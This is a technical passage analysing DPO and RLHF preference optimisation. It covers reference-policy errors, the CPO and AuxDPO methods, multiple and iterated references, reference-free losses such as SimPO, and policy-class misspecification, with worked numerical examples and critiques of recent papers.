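### The error from a wrong reference

Suppose that training used π_ref, but someone calculates the implicit reward with another policy π̃ in its place. The result is

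β·log(π/π̃) = β·log(π/π_ref) + β·log(π_ref/π̃).

The first term on the right is the correct implicit reward, so the error is β times the log-ratio of the two references. If the references differ, this error varies across responses to at least one prompt. If the log-ratio were the same for every response to a prompt, one reference would be a constant multiple of the other there, and they would be equal because both sum to one. Using the wrong reference therefore distorts at least one reward difference.

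In the first row of the table above, the true reference is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the rewards are 0, 0.3 and 0.6. Assuming a uniform reference instead gives:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Implicit reward with the true reference | −0.239 | 0.061 | 0.361 |
| Error, log(π_ref/π̃) | 0.405 | −0.105 | −0.511 |
| Implicit reward with a uniform reference | 0.167 | −0.044 | −0.149 |

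The last row is the sum of the two above it, up to rounding, and it ranks the responses in exactly the wrong order. Training raised C's probability and lowered A's, but not by enough to offset A's higher probability under the reference policy.

The error grows with β. If the developer had trained with β = 0.1, the same mistake would put C ahead of A by 0.51 instead of 0.6, and the ranking would be correct. The order of A and C reverses only when β exceeds about 0.65.

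Leaving out the reference matters much more with real language models, because their reference log-odds are far larger. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the difference in log-probability between the winning and losing responses in a public preference dataset had a standard deviation of 46.69 under the open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Even at β = 0.1, leaving out the reference would commonly change a reward difference by 4 or 5. A true reward difference of that size would mean that people choose the better response about 99% of the time.

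### When the reference favours the worse response

Yang and colleagues also make a more fundamental claim about the reference. Write δ_π for the log-odds that a policy gives the better of two responses against the worse one, δ_ref for the same log-odds under the reference policy, and Δr for the true reward difference, which is positive. By the exponential formula, the policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective has

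δ_π* = δ_ref + Δr/β.

If δ_ref is negative enough, this optimum still gives the worse response the higher probability. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if this never happens, meaning that

δ_ref > −Δr/β

for every pair in the data. When the condition fails, they say, RLHF stops at δ_π* while DPO keeps pushing δ_π upwards. They define an *undesirable solution space* of policies with δ_ref < δ_π < 0. Such a policy has improved on the reference, which lowers the DPO loss, but it still gives the worse response more often. They argue that training can get trapped there because DPO's gradient weakens as δ_π rises.

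To test the claim, let δ_ref = −2, Δr = 1 and β = 1, which violates the condition. If annotators compare the two responses a very large number of times, they prefer the better one in 73% of comparisons. RLHF learns a reward difference of 1 and then reaches δ = −2 + 1 = −1. The DPO loss is smallest when the implicit reward difference, β(δ_π − δ_ref), equals the log-odds of the annotators' choices, which is also 1, so DPO reaches δ = −1 too.

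Both methods end with a policy that favours the worse response by 73 to 27. The implicit reward is still higher for the better response, by −1 − (−2) = 1, which is the correct difference. With full data and an unrestricted policy, the same calculation works for any δ_ref, so the two methods have the same optimum whether or not the condition holds.

The proof goes wrong because it treats the response with the higher true reward as the winner of every recorded comparison. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the worse response wins 27% of the comparisons in this example. To show that RLHF's optimum is not DPO's, Yang and colleagues raise δ_π slightly and count only the comparisons that the better response won. The loss on those always falls. Counting all the comparisons gives a different answer:

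| Implicit reward difference | Loss when the better response won | Loss when the worse response won | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 1.313 | 0.582 |
| 1.5 | 0.201 | 1.701 | 0.605 |

When each pair in a dataset has only one label, neither an unrestricted DPO policy nor an unrestricted reward model has a finite optimum, whatever the sign of δ_π*. The condition on the reference therefore makes no difference in this case either.

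The two optima can be equal and still disagree with human rankings. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues accept that RLHF also gives the worse response a higher probability when their condition fails, and they describe this as the correct trade-off between reward and the KL penalty. A developer who dislikes the result can lower β. At β = 0.25, the optimum in the example has δ = −2 + 4 = 2, so the better response gets 88% of the probability, while the implicit reward difference is still 1.

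The gradient does weaken, which makes training take longer. The weight on a comparison that the better response won is σ(−β(δ_π − δ_ref)), which starts at 0.5 whatever δ_ref is. For a pair with δ_ref = −46.7 at β = 0.1, the weight has fallen to about 0.009 by the time δ_π reaches zero. Training that stops after a fixed number of steps may therefore leave the policy far from its optimum. But if the optimum has a negative δ, a policy in the undesirable solution space may have finished training.

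Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of pairs violate their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. This figure mostly measures how often the model gives the losing response a higher probability than the winning one, because the average Δr/β was only 0.20, while δ_ref had a standard deviation of 46.69. With β = 0.1, the average Δr was 0.02, and under the Bradley–Terry model either response in a pair with that difference would be almost equally likely to win. The reward scores were probably not on the log-odds scale that the condition requires.

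### Forcing the policy to agree with the labels

The proposed remedy, *constrained preference optimisation* (CPO), adds γ times the average of δ_π over the recorded pairs to the KL-regularised objective. With a positive γ, a policy gains directly from giving winners higher probabilities than losers. Yang and colleagues turn this into a DPO-style loss by subtracting a margin inside the logistic function:

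−log σ( β(δ_π − δ_ref) − m ), with m = γ·( 1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x) ).

The exact margin contains the optimal policy's probabilities, which are unknown, so the method uses the reference policy's instead. A second version imposes a minimum δ_π on every pair as a hard constraint, but it is analysed only in theory.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained with CPO and nine other methods, and the resulting models were tested on two benchmarks where a judge model compares answers. The length-controlled win rate corrects for judge models' bias toward long answers.

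| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.09% | 28.9% |
| SimPO (described below) | 25.91% | 30.0% |
| CPO | 26.57% | 32.6% |

CPO has the best score on both. Its 90% confidence interval on Arena-Hard lies just above DPO's but overlaps with SimPO's.

The gains were larger with poor references. Yang and colleagues made these references by fine-tuning the model on the rejected responses from part of the dataset, then trained with DPO and CPO on the rest.

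| Share of data used to spoil the reference | Pairs violating the condition | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.23% | 27.60% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.48% | 27.35% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 15.98% | 24.34% |

The last two columns give length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, scored by a newer judge than in the previous table. These results are good evidence that CPO handles a bad starting point better. The experiment doesn't test whether DPO and RLHF are equivalent, because it didn't train a policy by RLHF from the same references. A KL penalty towards a spoiled reference would also limit RLHF.

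The printed margin is also hard to reconcile with the experiments. If the reference policy gives each token of a 20-token response a probability of 0.5, the whole response has a probability of about one in a million. At γ = 0.25, the value in the main experiments, m would exceed 250,000, and the gradient weight would be essentially 1 for every pair. Changing γ would then have almost no effect, yet Yang and colleagues report win rates of 26.46% at γ = 0.10 and 33.97% at γ = 0.25. Their code presumably normalises the probabilities in some way.

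The margin distorts the recovered rewards. Suppose the true reward difference is 1, the margin is 1, and each response wins in the proportion that the true difference implies. The loss is then smallest at an implicit reward difference of about 1.65. Subtracting the margin gives 0.65, which is also wrong. Because the margin depends on the reference probabilities, the distortion varies from pair to pair.

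### Several references at once

A developer may want to stay close to more than one model, for instance a general assistant and a specialist in medicine. One way is to penalise a weighted sum of KL divergences, Σ αᵢ·KL(π‖πᵢ), where the positive weights αᵢ add to one. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* gives the exact solution. Writing out the divergences and collecting the logarithms gives

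Σ αᵢ·KL(π‖πᵢ) = KL(π‖π_α) − log F(x), with π_α(y|x) = Π πᵢ(y|x)^αᵢ / F(x),

where F(x) makes the probabilities of π_α add to one. Since F(x) doesn't depend on π, the problem is the same as before with a single reference, π_α, the normalised weighted geometric mean of the originals.

The references (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), weighted equally, have a normalised geometric mean of (0.257, 0.345, 0.398). Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards 0, 0.3 and 0.6, and β = 1. Someone who computed the implicit reward from the optimal policy using only the first reference would put B ahead of A by 1.10 and C ahead of B by 0.85, although both differences should be 0.3.

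DPO doesn't need to compute F(x), which for a language model would take a sum over all possible responses. F(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the loss, as Z does. The implicit reward difference is β·(δ_π − Σ αᵢδᵢ), where δ_π and δᵢ are the log-odds between the two responses under the policy and the i-th reference. A developer can calculate it from each model's log-probabilities on the two responses.

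A geometric mean is zero whenever one of its factors is zero, so the optimal policy can produce only responses that all the references can produce. Under forward KL, the combined reference is the ordinary weighted average, which gives positive probability to every response that at least one reference can produce.

An earlier method by Le and colleagues optimised a lower bound on the same reverse KL objective, which gave a weighted harmonic mean. In the example, the normalised mean is (0.217, 0.391, 0.391), so using it to recover rewards from the exact optimum would again introduce an error.

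### A new reference each round

Developers sometimes train in rounds, collecting new comparisons each time and using the last round's policy as the next reference. Suppose that each round reaches its exact optimum with the same β, and that round k uses the reward r_k. Applying the exponential formula repeatedly gives

π_k(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( (r₁(x,y) + ... + r_k(x,y))/β ).

The rewards accumulate. If every round has the same reward, k rounds at β produce the same policy as a single round at β/k, so the penalty relative to the original model becomes weaker with each round. Starting from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) with rewards 0, 0.3 and 0.6 and β = 1:

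| Round | Policy | C minus A, relative to the original model | C minus A, relative to the previous round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.394, 0.319, 0.287) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | (0.292, 0.320, 0.388) | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | (0.204, 0.301, 0.494) | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 10 | (0.006, 0.069, 0.925) | 6.0 | 0.6 |

Comparing the final policy with the original model gives the right ranking here, but the reward differences are too large by a factor equal to the number of rounds. Dividing by that number corrects them only if the reward was the same in every round. If the second round's annotators had exactly the opposite preferences to the first round's, the policy after two rounds would return to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and its log-ratio to the original model would be zero for every response, even though both groups had clear preferences.

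When β changes between rounds, the sum weights each reward by 1/β_k, so rounds with a small β dominate. Errors in the learned rewards accumulate in the same way. Independent random errors partly cancel, so their sum grows more slowly than a sum of identical rewards, but a bias that recurs in every round, such as overrating long answers, grows as fast as the true reward.

### Training without a reference

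Some methods leave the reference out of the loss. The simplest replaces β·log(π/π_ref) with β·log π. Over a finite set of responses, this is DPO with a uniform reference, because dividing by the same probability for every response shifts all the scores by the same constant. With full data, rewards of 0, 0.3 and 0.6 and β = 1, training ends at about (0.240, 0.324, 0.437), even if it starts from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). For this policy, the differences in β·log π equal the reward differences.

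The policy to divide by is therefore the one in the loss, which need not be the one that training started from. Using β·log π on a DPO-trained policy leaves out a reference that mattered, and dividing a reference-free policy by its starting point brings in one that did not. (In practice, training that stops early leaves some influence of the starting point in either case.)

SimPO, which Yu Meng, Mengzhou Xia and Danqi Chen introduced in 2024, uses the average log-probability per token, (β/|y|)·log π(y|x), where |y| is the response's length in tokens. Yang and colleagues object that this score is a heuristic that does not come from the KL-regularised objective. That is correct, but it doesn't follow that the score cannot recover a reward. To match rewards r up to a prompt-only shift c(x), the policy must satisfy

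π(y|x) = exp( |y|·(r(x,y) + c(x))/β ).

For finitely many responses, the sum of these probabilities rises continuously from zero to infinity as c(x) increases, so exactly one value of c(x) makes them add to one. An unrestricted policy can therefore represent any set of reward differences through SimPO's score, as it can through DPO's.

The policy that corresponds to a given reward changes. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, equally good, one of 10 tokens and one of 20. Their SimPO scores are equal only if their average log-probabilities per token are equal, so the longer response's probability must be the square of the shorter one's. Since the two probabilities add to one, they are 0.618 for the short response and 0.382 for the long one. SimPO's score is then correctly the same for both, while β·log π would be 0.48β higher for the short one.

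The full SimPO loss also subtracts a fixed margin. When each response in a pair is sometimes preferred to the other, this margin inflates reward differences, as CPO's does, so the recovery is exact only when the margin is zero.

### When the log-ratio is the right reward

A reference-free score can also recover the reward, so the case for DPO's log-ratio has to depend on the policy it produces. In *Differential Information*, Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) give conditions under which the log-ratio is the right choice. They start with the developer's target policy π* and ask what properties the comparisons must have for training to reach it.

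Won and colleagues define the *differential information distribution* as the ratio π*/π_ref, normalised to sum to one. It describes how the reference must change to become the target. In their setting, the winning responses come from π_ref and the losing ones from another policy, π_l, and the ratio π_ref/π_l must be proportional to (π*/π_ref)^β. People's choices then follow the Bradley–Terry model with reward β·log(π*/π_ref), and DPO recovers π*. Won and colleagues prove that, on such data, the log-ratio is the only form of reward that recovers π*, up to an additive constant.

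Solving their condition for the losing responses gives

π_l(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · ( π_ref(y)/π*(y) )^β.

Let the reference policy give responses A, B and C probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), let the target be (0.394, 0.319, 0.287), and set β = 1. The losing responses should then come from the distribution (0.601, 0.267, 0.132). A is the most common winning response, but it appears even more often as the losing one. In pairs of A and C, C wins 65% of the time, as expected from a reward difference of 0.6.

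Reference-free training on the same data would recover the same rewards but end at (0.240, 0.324, 0.437) instead of the target. The uniqueness result is therefore about reaching π*, and a reward can still be read from a policy in other ways. The log-ratio leads to the right policy when the comparisons describe how the reference should change, and the reference-free score does when they describe the desired policy directly, so that π* is proportional to exp(r/β).

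Won and colleagues link their condition to the idea that the log-odds between better and worse responses should increase from π_l to π_ref and again from π_ref to π*. A shared ordering is not enough to meet the condition. If log(π_ref/π_l) is 0, 1 and 2 for three responses, up to a constant, and log(π*/π_ref) is 0, 1 and 5, both log-ratios put the responses in the same order, but no β scales one set of differences to match the other.

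The first test of the theory used artificial data built to meet the condition. DPO's log-ratio came closer to the target policy than four other losses, including SimPO. This confirms the mathematics but can't show whether real preferences meet the condition.

For real data, Won and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small open language model, on two instruction-following datasets, UltraFeedback and Magpie-Pro. They used the log-ratio in some runs and β·log π in others, at four values of β from 0.02 to 0.2, and scored the resulting policies with a separate reward model. The policies trained with the log-ratio scored higher. They conclude that these datasets are better understood as describing a change to the reference policy than as describing the target policy.

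The result supports keeping the reference in the loss, but it has a simpler explanation. The reference policy already produces fluent text, and the comparisons include almost none of the possible texts. When the loss includes the reference, training only has to fit a correction to it, rather than fitting the whole policy from the comparisons as a reference-free loss requires. The log-ratio could therefore produce better policies even if annotators had judged the responses without regard to the reference.

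## Too few parameters: a three-response example where DPO goes wrong

Most of the guarantees so far needed a policy class that contains the KL-regularised optimum. A language model has billions of parameters but vastly more possible responses, so it cannot set every response's probability separately, and its policy class may not contain that optimum. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO can then produce a policy with a lower expected reward than the reference policy, even with unlimited comparisons, preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model, and exact optimisation.

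### DPO as a weighted projection

For one prompt with k responses, a reward is determined by k − 1 independent reward differences and a shift that depends only on the prompt. If a policy has fewer than k − 1 adjustable parameters, its implicit reward can represent only some combinations of these differences. DPO is misspecified when the true reward's differences are not one of those combinations.

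Which of the expressible rewards does DPO choose? Take one pair of responses, and let p be the true probability that the first beats the second and q the probability that the implicit reward predicts. With a very large number of comparisons, the first response wins a share p of them, and the average DPO loss on the pair is

−p·log q − (1 − p)·log(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q).

Here H(p) is the entropy of the annotators' choice, which does not depend on the policy, and KL(p ‖ q) is the KL divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities. If annotators compare pair i a total of n_i times, DPO therefore looks for the policy in the class that minimises

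Σ n_i · KL(p_i ‖ q_i).

Gopalan and colleagues describe this as a projection of the true reward onto the set of expressible rewards, where the counts n_i help determine which expressible reward is closest. When the true reward is expressible, the minimum is zero and the counts don't matter, as long as the comparisons connect all the responses. When it isn't, DPO trades errors on some pairs against errors on others, giving more weight to pairs with more comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues found the same weighting for preferences that no reward fits. In this example, a reward does fit the preferences, but the policy class can't express it.

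### One parameter for three responses

The example in the paper has one prompt and three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The reference policy is uniform, so its expected reward is 1. The policy class has a single parameter θ:

π_θ = (e^θ, e^−θ, 1) / (e^θ + e^−θ + 1).

This is a log-linear class whose only feature is 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C, and θ = 0 gives the reference policy. Raising θ makes A more likely and B less likely, while the log-probability of C always stays halfway between theirs. The implicit rewards of A, B and C are βθ, −βθ and 0, up to a shift, so no θ can produce the true order B, A, C.

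Each pair of responses calls for a different βθ:

| Pair | True reward difference | Implicit reward difference | βθ that fits this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | −1 | 2βθ | −0.5 |
| A minus C | 1 | βθ | 1 |
| B minus C | 2 | −βθ | −2 |

If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO sets βθ close to 1. The data show correctly that A is better than C, but the only way for this policy to favour A over C is to raise θ, which pushes B down. At β = 10 the results for different datasets are:

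| Comparisons | θ | Policy | Expected reward | Objective J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost all A–C | 0.100 | (0.367, 0.301, 0.332) | 0.968 | 0.935 |
| Almost all A–B | −0.050 | (0.317, 0.350, 0.333) | 1.017 | 1.009 |
| Almost all B–C | −0.200 | (0.269, 0.402, 0.329) | 1.073 | 0.941 |
| All pairs equally | −0.043 | (0.319, 0.348, 0.333) | 1.014 | 1.008 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −0.053 | (0.316, 0.351, 0.333) | 1.018 | 1.009 |

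In the first row, the best response has become less likely and the second-best more likely, and the expected reward has fallen below 1. It equals 1 + (e^−θ − 1)/(e^θ + e^−θ + 1), which is below 1 for every positive θ. The third row has the highest expected reward in the table, but its J is also below the reference policy's value of 1. The B–C comparisons make DPO move θ in the right direction, but about four times as far as the KL penalty justifies.

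The loss of 0.032 in the first row is small because a penalty of β = 10 keeps the policy close to the reference. At β = 0.1, data dominated by A–C comparisons would give θ ≈ 10, and the policy would produce A almost every time, for a reward of 1. The best policy in the same class at that β produces B almost every time, for a reward of 2.

### Why more data and full coverage do not help

The table already assumes unlimited data, since it uses the exact choice probabilities. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions would only reduce sampling noise around the wrong answer. To change the answer, a developer has to change the proportions. Write n_AB, n_AC and n_BC for the number of comparisons of each pair. Differentiating the loss at θ = 0 shows that DPO moves in the wrong direction whenever

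n_AC > 2·n_AB + 1.65·n_BC,

whatever the value of β. If the A–B and B–C pairs are equally common, this happens once A–C makes up more than about 65% of the data. An unrestricted policy would recover every reward difference from the same comparisons, because they connect all three responses.

Coverage doesn't prevent the failure either. Yuda Song and colleagues argued in 2024 that DPO needs a bound on how far any policy in the class can raise a response's probability relative to the reference policy. This example meets that condition because the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third, so no policy can raise a probability by a factor of more than 3. DPO still fails, so Gopalan and colleagues conclude that coverage of this kind is not sufficient.

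They also ran the example with finite counts. With 50 comparisons of A and C and 5 of each other pair, DPO ended at θ = 0.40 with an expected reward of 0.895. With 10 comparisons of each pair, it ended at θ = −0.43 with an expected reward of 1.17. These values match the formulas at β = 1. In the unbalanced case, IPO and DPOP, a DPO variant that adds a penalty to keep the chosen response's probability high, also moved the wrong way, though only to θ = 0.10.

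If both responses in every pair came independently from the uniform reference policy, the three pairs would be equally common, and DPO would move θ in the right direction for any three rewards, because every term in the derivative that doesn't cancel has the sign of A's reward minus B's. The reversal in this example needs pairs from another source, such as a different model's responses or a filtered dataset. Developers often train on such data, so the example is relevant to practice, but it doesn't show how often real data are unbalanced enough to cause a reversal.

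### What RLHF does with the same policy class

Suppose RLHF's reward model has learned the true reward exactly. RLHF's second stage then maximises J over the same one-parameter class. If the optimisation is exact, the resulting policy's expected reward cannot be lower than the reference policy's. The reference policy belongs to the class and its J equals its expected reward, so the best policy's J is at least that high. The best policy's expected reward equals its J plus β times its KL divergence from the reference policy, which cannot be negative.

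When β is large compared with the reward differences, the best policy stays near the reference policy, and Gopalan and colleagues derive an explicit formula for it. Let θ_ref be the reference policy's parameters, let Δ = θ − θ_ref, and let g(x,y) be the gradient of log π_θ(y|x) with respect to the parameters at θ_ref. All the averages below are over prompts and the reference policy's responses. A small change Δ raises the expected reward by about Δ·E[r·g]. The KL divergence has its minimum of zero at Δ = 0, so it has no first-order term, and its second-order term is ½·ΔᵀFΔ, where F = E[g·gᵀ] is the *Fisher information matrix*. Therefore

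J(θ) ≈ J(θ_ref) + Δ·E[r·g] − (β/2)·ΔᵀFΔ,

and setting the derivative to zero gives

Δ = (1/β) · F⁻¹ · E[r·g].

(If F has no inverse, a pseudo-inverse takes its place.) This is a step of *natural policy gradient*, which Sham Kakade introduced in 2001, with step size 1/β. It limits the change in the policy's probabilities, as the KL penalty does, whereas an ordinary gradient step limits the change in the parameters.

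In the example, g is 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C. This gives F = 2/3 and E[r·g] = (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3, so Δ is −0.5/β, or −0.05 at β = 10. The exact optimum at β = 10 is −0.0526.

The expression F⁻¹·E[r·g] is also the formula for a least-squares regression of the reward on g. So at large β, RLHF and DPO both approximate the true reward with a reward the policy can express. RLHF weights the errors by how often the reference policy produces each response, and DPO weights them by how often annotators compared each pair. The two fits are close when the pairs come from the reference policy and the reward differences are small enough for the logistic function to be nearly linear.

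RLHF's local solution depends on the reward only through E[r·g], so adding any δ(x,y) with E[δ·g] = 0 to the reward leaves the solution unchanged. These functions form the *null space* of the matrix that maps a reward to E[r·g], and rewards that differ by a member of the null space belong to the same equivalence class. Shifts that depend only on the prompt are always in the null space, because g averages to zero over the reference policy's responses to any prompt. For an unrestricted policy, the null space contains only these shifts, so the equivalence classes are the same as in the original DPO paper, but a restricted policy has a larger null space.

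In the example, the condition E[δ·g] = 0 means only that δ is the same for A and B. The reward of C can be anything:

| Rewards of A, B, C | Position of C | RLHF optimum, large-β formula at β = 10 | Exact optimum at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 0 | Worst | −0.05 | −0.0526 |
| 1, 2, 3 | Best | −0.05 | −0.0476 |
| −0.5, 0.5, 0 | Middle | −0.05 | −0.0500 |

Someone with only the RLHF policy could hardly tell these three cases apart. The policy's implicit reward would be the one in the last row, up to a shift. Gopalan and colleagues prove that at large β this is always the member of the class with the smallest mean square under the reference policy. For the true rewards 1, 2 and 0, the implicit reward correctly puts B ahead of A by 1, but it also puts C ahead of A by 0.5, although A is actually better than C by 1. The best policy in the class is therefore a bad source of rewards, and more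 training cannot change that. RLHF still has the correct rewards in its separate reward model.

### AuxDPO

The proposed repair, *AuxDPO*, aims to make DPO end at RLHF's policy. It gives each response in the training data an extra adjustable number δ(x,y), and adds these numbers to the implicit rewards inside the loss. Writing r̂ for the implicit reward, the loss for one comparison is

−log σ( r̂(x,y_w) − r̂(x,y_l) + δ(x,y_w) − δ(x,y_l) ), subject to E[δ·g] = 0.

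At large β, every reward is the sum of a part that the policy can express and a part in the null space. In the example,

(1, 2, 0) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (1.5, 1.5, 0).

With δ = (1.5, 1.5, 0) and βθ = −0.5, AuxDPO fits all three pairs exactly, so how often annotators compared each pair no longer matters. Because the policy and δ together can express any reward, AuxDPO still needs comparisons that connect the responses, just as an unrestricted policy does. In the simulations, it ended at θ = −0.50 with an expected reward of about 1.20 on both the balanced and the unbalanced data.

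Gopalan and colleagues write that AuxDPO keeps the correct preference order in this test. The policy they report, (0.19, 0.51, 0.30), correctly favours B but puts C above A, as every policy in this class that favours B must. The sum r̂ + δ has the correct differences, but δ has values only for the training responses, so the sum can't be used to score a new one.

The simulations also show how much AuxDPO loses when β is not large. At β = 1, the exact RLHF optimum is θ ≈ −1.00, with J = 1.154. AuxDPO's θ of −0.50 has J = 1.121, compared with 1 for the reference policy, so it achieves a little under 80% of the possible improvement. The formal guarantee is that, for large enough β, AuxDPO's θ is within a small error of RLHF's. This doesn't distinguish AuxDPO from ordinary DPO, because at large β the θ of all three methods is close to θ_ref. It is more useful to compare β(θ − θ_ref), which in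 the example is −0.5 for AuxDPO and can be as high as 1 for DPO.

Real language models pose a bigger difficulty. The paper estimates E[δ·g] from the training responses, and each response's gradient has one entry per trainable parameter. An 8-billion-parameter model has far more parameters than there are training responses, so these gradients will usually be linearly independent. Then only δ = 0 satisfies the estimated constraint, which reduces AuxDPO to DPO. The implementation for large models avoids this by replacing the constraint with a penalty on each batch and adding a small term that favours larger δ. The trained δ is then generally outside the null space, so the theory no longer determines its effect on the policy.

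AuxDPO nevertheless did well in the experiments. The out-of-domain test evaluated three models trained on UltraFeedback, using RewardBench v2 (about 1,870 prompts with chosen and rejected responses) and MMLU-Pro (about 12,000 multiple-choice questions). For MMLU-Pro, the correct answer served as the chosen response and an incorrect one as the rejected response. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model.

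| Model | RewardBench v2: DPO | RewardBench v2: AuxDPO | MMLU-Pro: DPO | MMLU-Pro: AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.31 | 32.44 | 8.16 | 14.28 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14.11 | 43.27 | 6.25 | 12.52 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −8.16 | 18.36 | 11.34 | 22.22 |

Here the trained model is correct on a pair if it gives the chosen response a higher log-probability than the rejected one. Measuring this doesn't require the model to generate any text. If a base model were right on 50% of pairs, a relative gain of 32.44% would take it to about 66%, and a gain of 14.31% to about 57%. The measure doesn't subtract the reference policy's log-probabilities, so it is not the accuracy of the implicit reward, which, as an earlier section showed, can rank two responses correctly while the policy still prefers the worse one.

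A separate MMLU-Pro test did score the answers that Llama-3.1-8B generated. The base model got 25.4% right, and training on UltraFeedback raised this to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO also beat DPO when Gopalan and colleagues trained and tested on different parts of the same benchmark, though usually by less. IPO beat AuxDPO in one case, the 1B model's out-of-domain MMLU-Pro test, by 14.58 to 12.52.

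In further experiments they trained only some of each model's layers, and they report that AuxDPO had a clear advantage when they trained only the last layer or a small adapter in it. This would be expected if a lack of capacity causes DPO's problems. But the extra numbers could also help in a simpler way, because each δ can account for part of a label, so the policy doesn't have to change as much to fit an unusual or mistaken comparison. An experiment that kept δ but left out the null-space penalty would help to separate the two explanations.

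### Which method wins when a class is too small

RLHF has two model classes, one for rewards and one for policies, and either can be too small. Shi and colleagues consider each combination of adequate and too-small classes, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation. They measure performance by J under the true reward, whereas Nika and colleagues used the expected reward without the penalty. Shi and colleagues also include *online DPO*, which draws new pairs of responses during training, often from the current policy, and collects labels for them.

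| True reward in the reward class? | Optimal policy in the policy class? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best policy in the class; DPO can do worse, and online DPO may not help |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches the optimum; RLHF can do worse |
| No | No, and the two classes are equivalent | RLHF and DPO tie; online DPO can beat both |
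| No | No, and one class is larger | Either RLHF or DPO can win |

Their example for the second row uses essentially the same policy class as the one above and a uniform reference policy, but the rewards are 1, 1 and 0. A and B are equally good, so the comparisons between them are best fit by θ = 0. The A–C comparisons push θ up and the B–C comparisons push it down, and with equal counts these effects cancel. DPO therefore stays at the uniform policy for every β, with J = 0.67. RLHF at β = 0.1 can reach J = 0.89 by putting almost all the probability on either A or B, leaving very little on C.

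Gopalan and colleagues call this example degenerate and symmetric, and point out that in their own example DPO makes the policy worse than the reference instead of leaving it unchanged. But the symmetric example shows a limit of AuxDPO. The reward (1, 1, 0) lies in the null space, so AuxDPO also stays at the uniform policy. This is correct when β is above one third, because RLHF stays there too. Below one third, the best policy in the class is far from the reference, and AuxDPO cannot find it because its formula describes only policies near the reference.

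For the third row, Shi and colleagues keep these rewards and move the restriction to the reward model, which must now score C halfway between A and B. Its best fit gives all three the same score, so RLHF returns the reference policy. DPO with an unrestricted policy learns the correct differences.

RLHF and DPO give the same policy when the reward class and the policy class can express the same rewards, for example when a linear reward and a log-linear policy share their features. Online DPO can do better because it changes which pairs annotators compare, and so changes the weights in the projection. In one example, responses A, B and C have rewards of 24, 12 and 0, β is 1, and θ must lie between −2 and 2. With equal numbers of each pair, DPO settles at θ ≈ 0.76, where J is about 15.6, because the B–C comparisons pull θ down even though A is far better than both. If the pairs come from the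 current policy, B becomes rarer as A becomes more common, so the B–C pairs lose most of their weight. Training then continues to θ = 2, the best policy in the class, where J is about 20.3.

A larger reward class can make RLHF do worse. In one construction, the additional reward ranks the responses correctly but exaggerates the differences between them. It fits the comparisons better than any reward in the smaller class, so RLHF moves the policy further than is optimal under the true reward. The resulting loss is only about 0.000005, so the example proves that RLHF can lose but gives no reason to expect a large loss.

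Shi and colleagues tested the table's predictions by fine-tuning GPT-2 Large, an old model with 774 million parameters, with another model serving as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layer and output. RLHF did better when only the policy was weak, and online DPO did better when only the reward model was. When both were weak, RLHF did worse, which they attribute to the reward model being too weak. The results fit the theory, but they come from one small model and three random seeds.

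### Sparse rewards and limited data

With limited data, the two methods can differ even when both classes contain the right answer. Shi and colleagues find that they need the same number of comparisons if the reward and the policy are linear in the same features of whole responses, which agrees with the earlier section on linear rewards. They therefore construct a task with two-token responses. The part of the reward that depends on the first token uses only k of d features, with k much smaller than d. Fitting a reward model means estimating those k weights. The best policy's choice of first token also depends on the rewards still available from the second, which adds a term that can involve all d features.

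They measure the average squared error in the reward differences between the compared responses, after n comparisons:

- a reward model trained with an ℓ1 penalty, which pushes unneeded weights to zero, has an error of at most order √(k·log d / n);
- DPO has an error of at least order d/n.

For d = 10,000, k = 10 and n = 100,000, these rates are 0.03 and 0.10, ignoring constants. They depend on n differently, so they are equal at about 1.1 million comparisons, and at 10 million they are 0.003 and 0.001. The result therefore favours RLHF only when data are scarce relative to the number of features. With more data, the reward model can be fitted without the penalty, because ordinary maximum likelihood has an error of order d/n in this kind of problem.

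The corresponding result for policies is weaker. The bound on RLHF's shortfall in J contains the fourth root of k·log d / n, which is 0.17 at 100,000 comparisons, while the bound for DPO still contains d/n, or 0.10. Both also include factors that depend on the data, so the bounds don't establish which policy is better at this sample size.

Part of the reward model's advantage comes from the penalty, not from its being a separate model. In this task, the extra term in DPO's target depends only on the features, the reference policy and the second token's weights, which the analysis fixes at their true values for both methods. A developer could therefore calculate the term and penalise DPO's weights for their distance from it instead of from zero. DPO would then have the same √(k·log d / n) rate as the reward model, by a lemma that Shi and colleagues prove for penalties of this kind. Ordinary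 DPO training does not include this correction.

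## Responses built token by token

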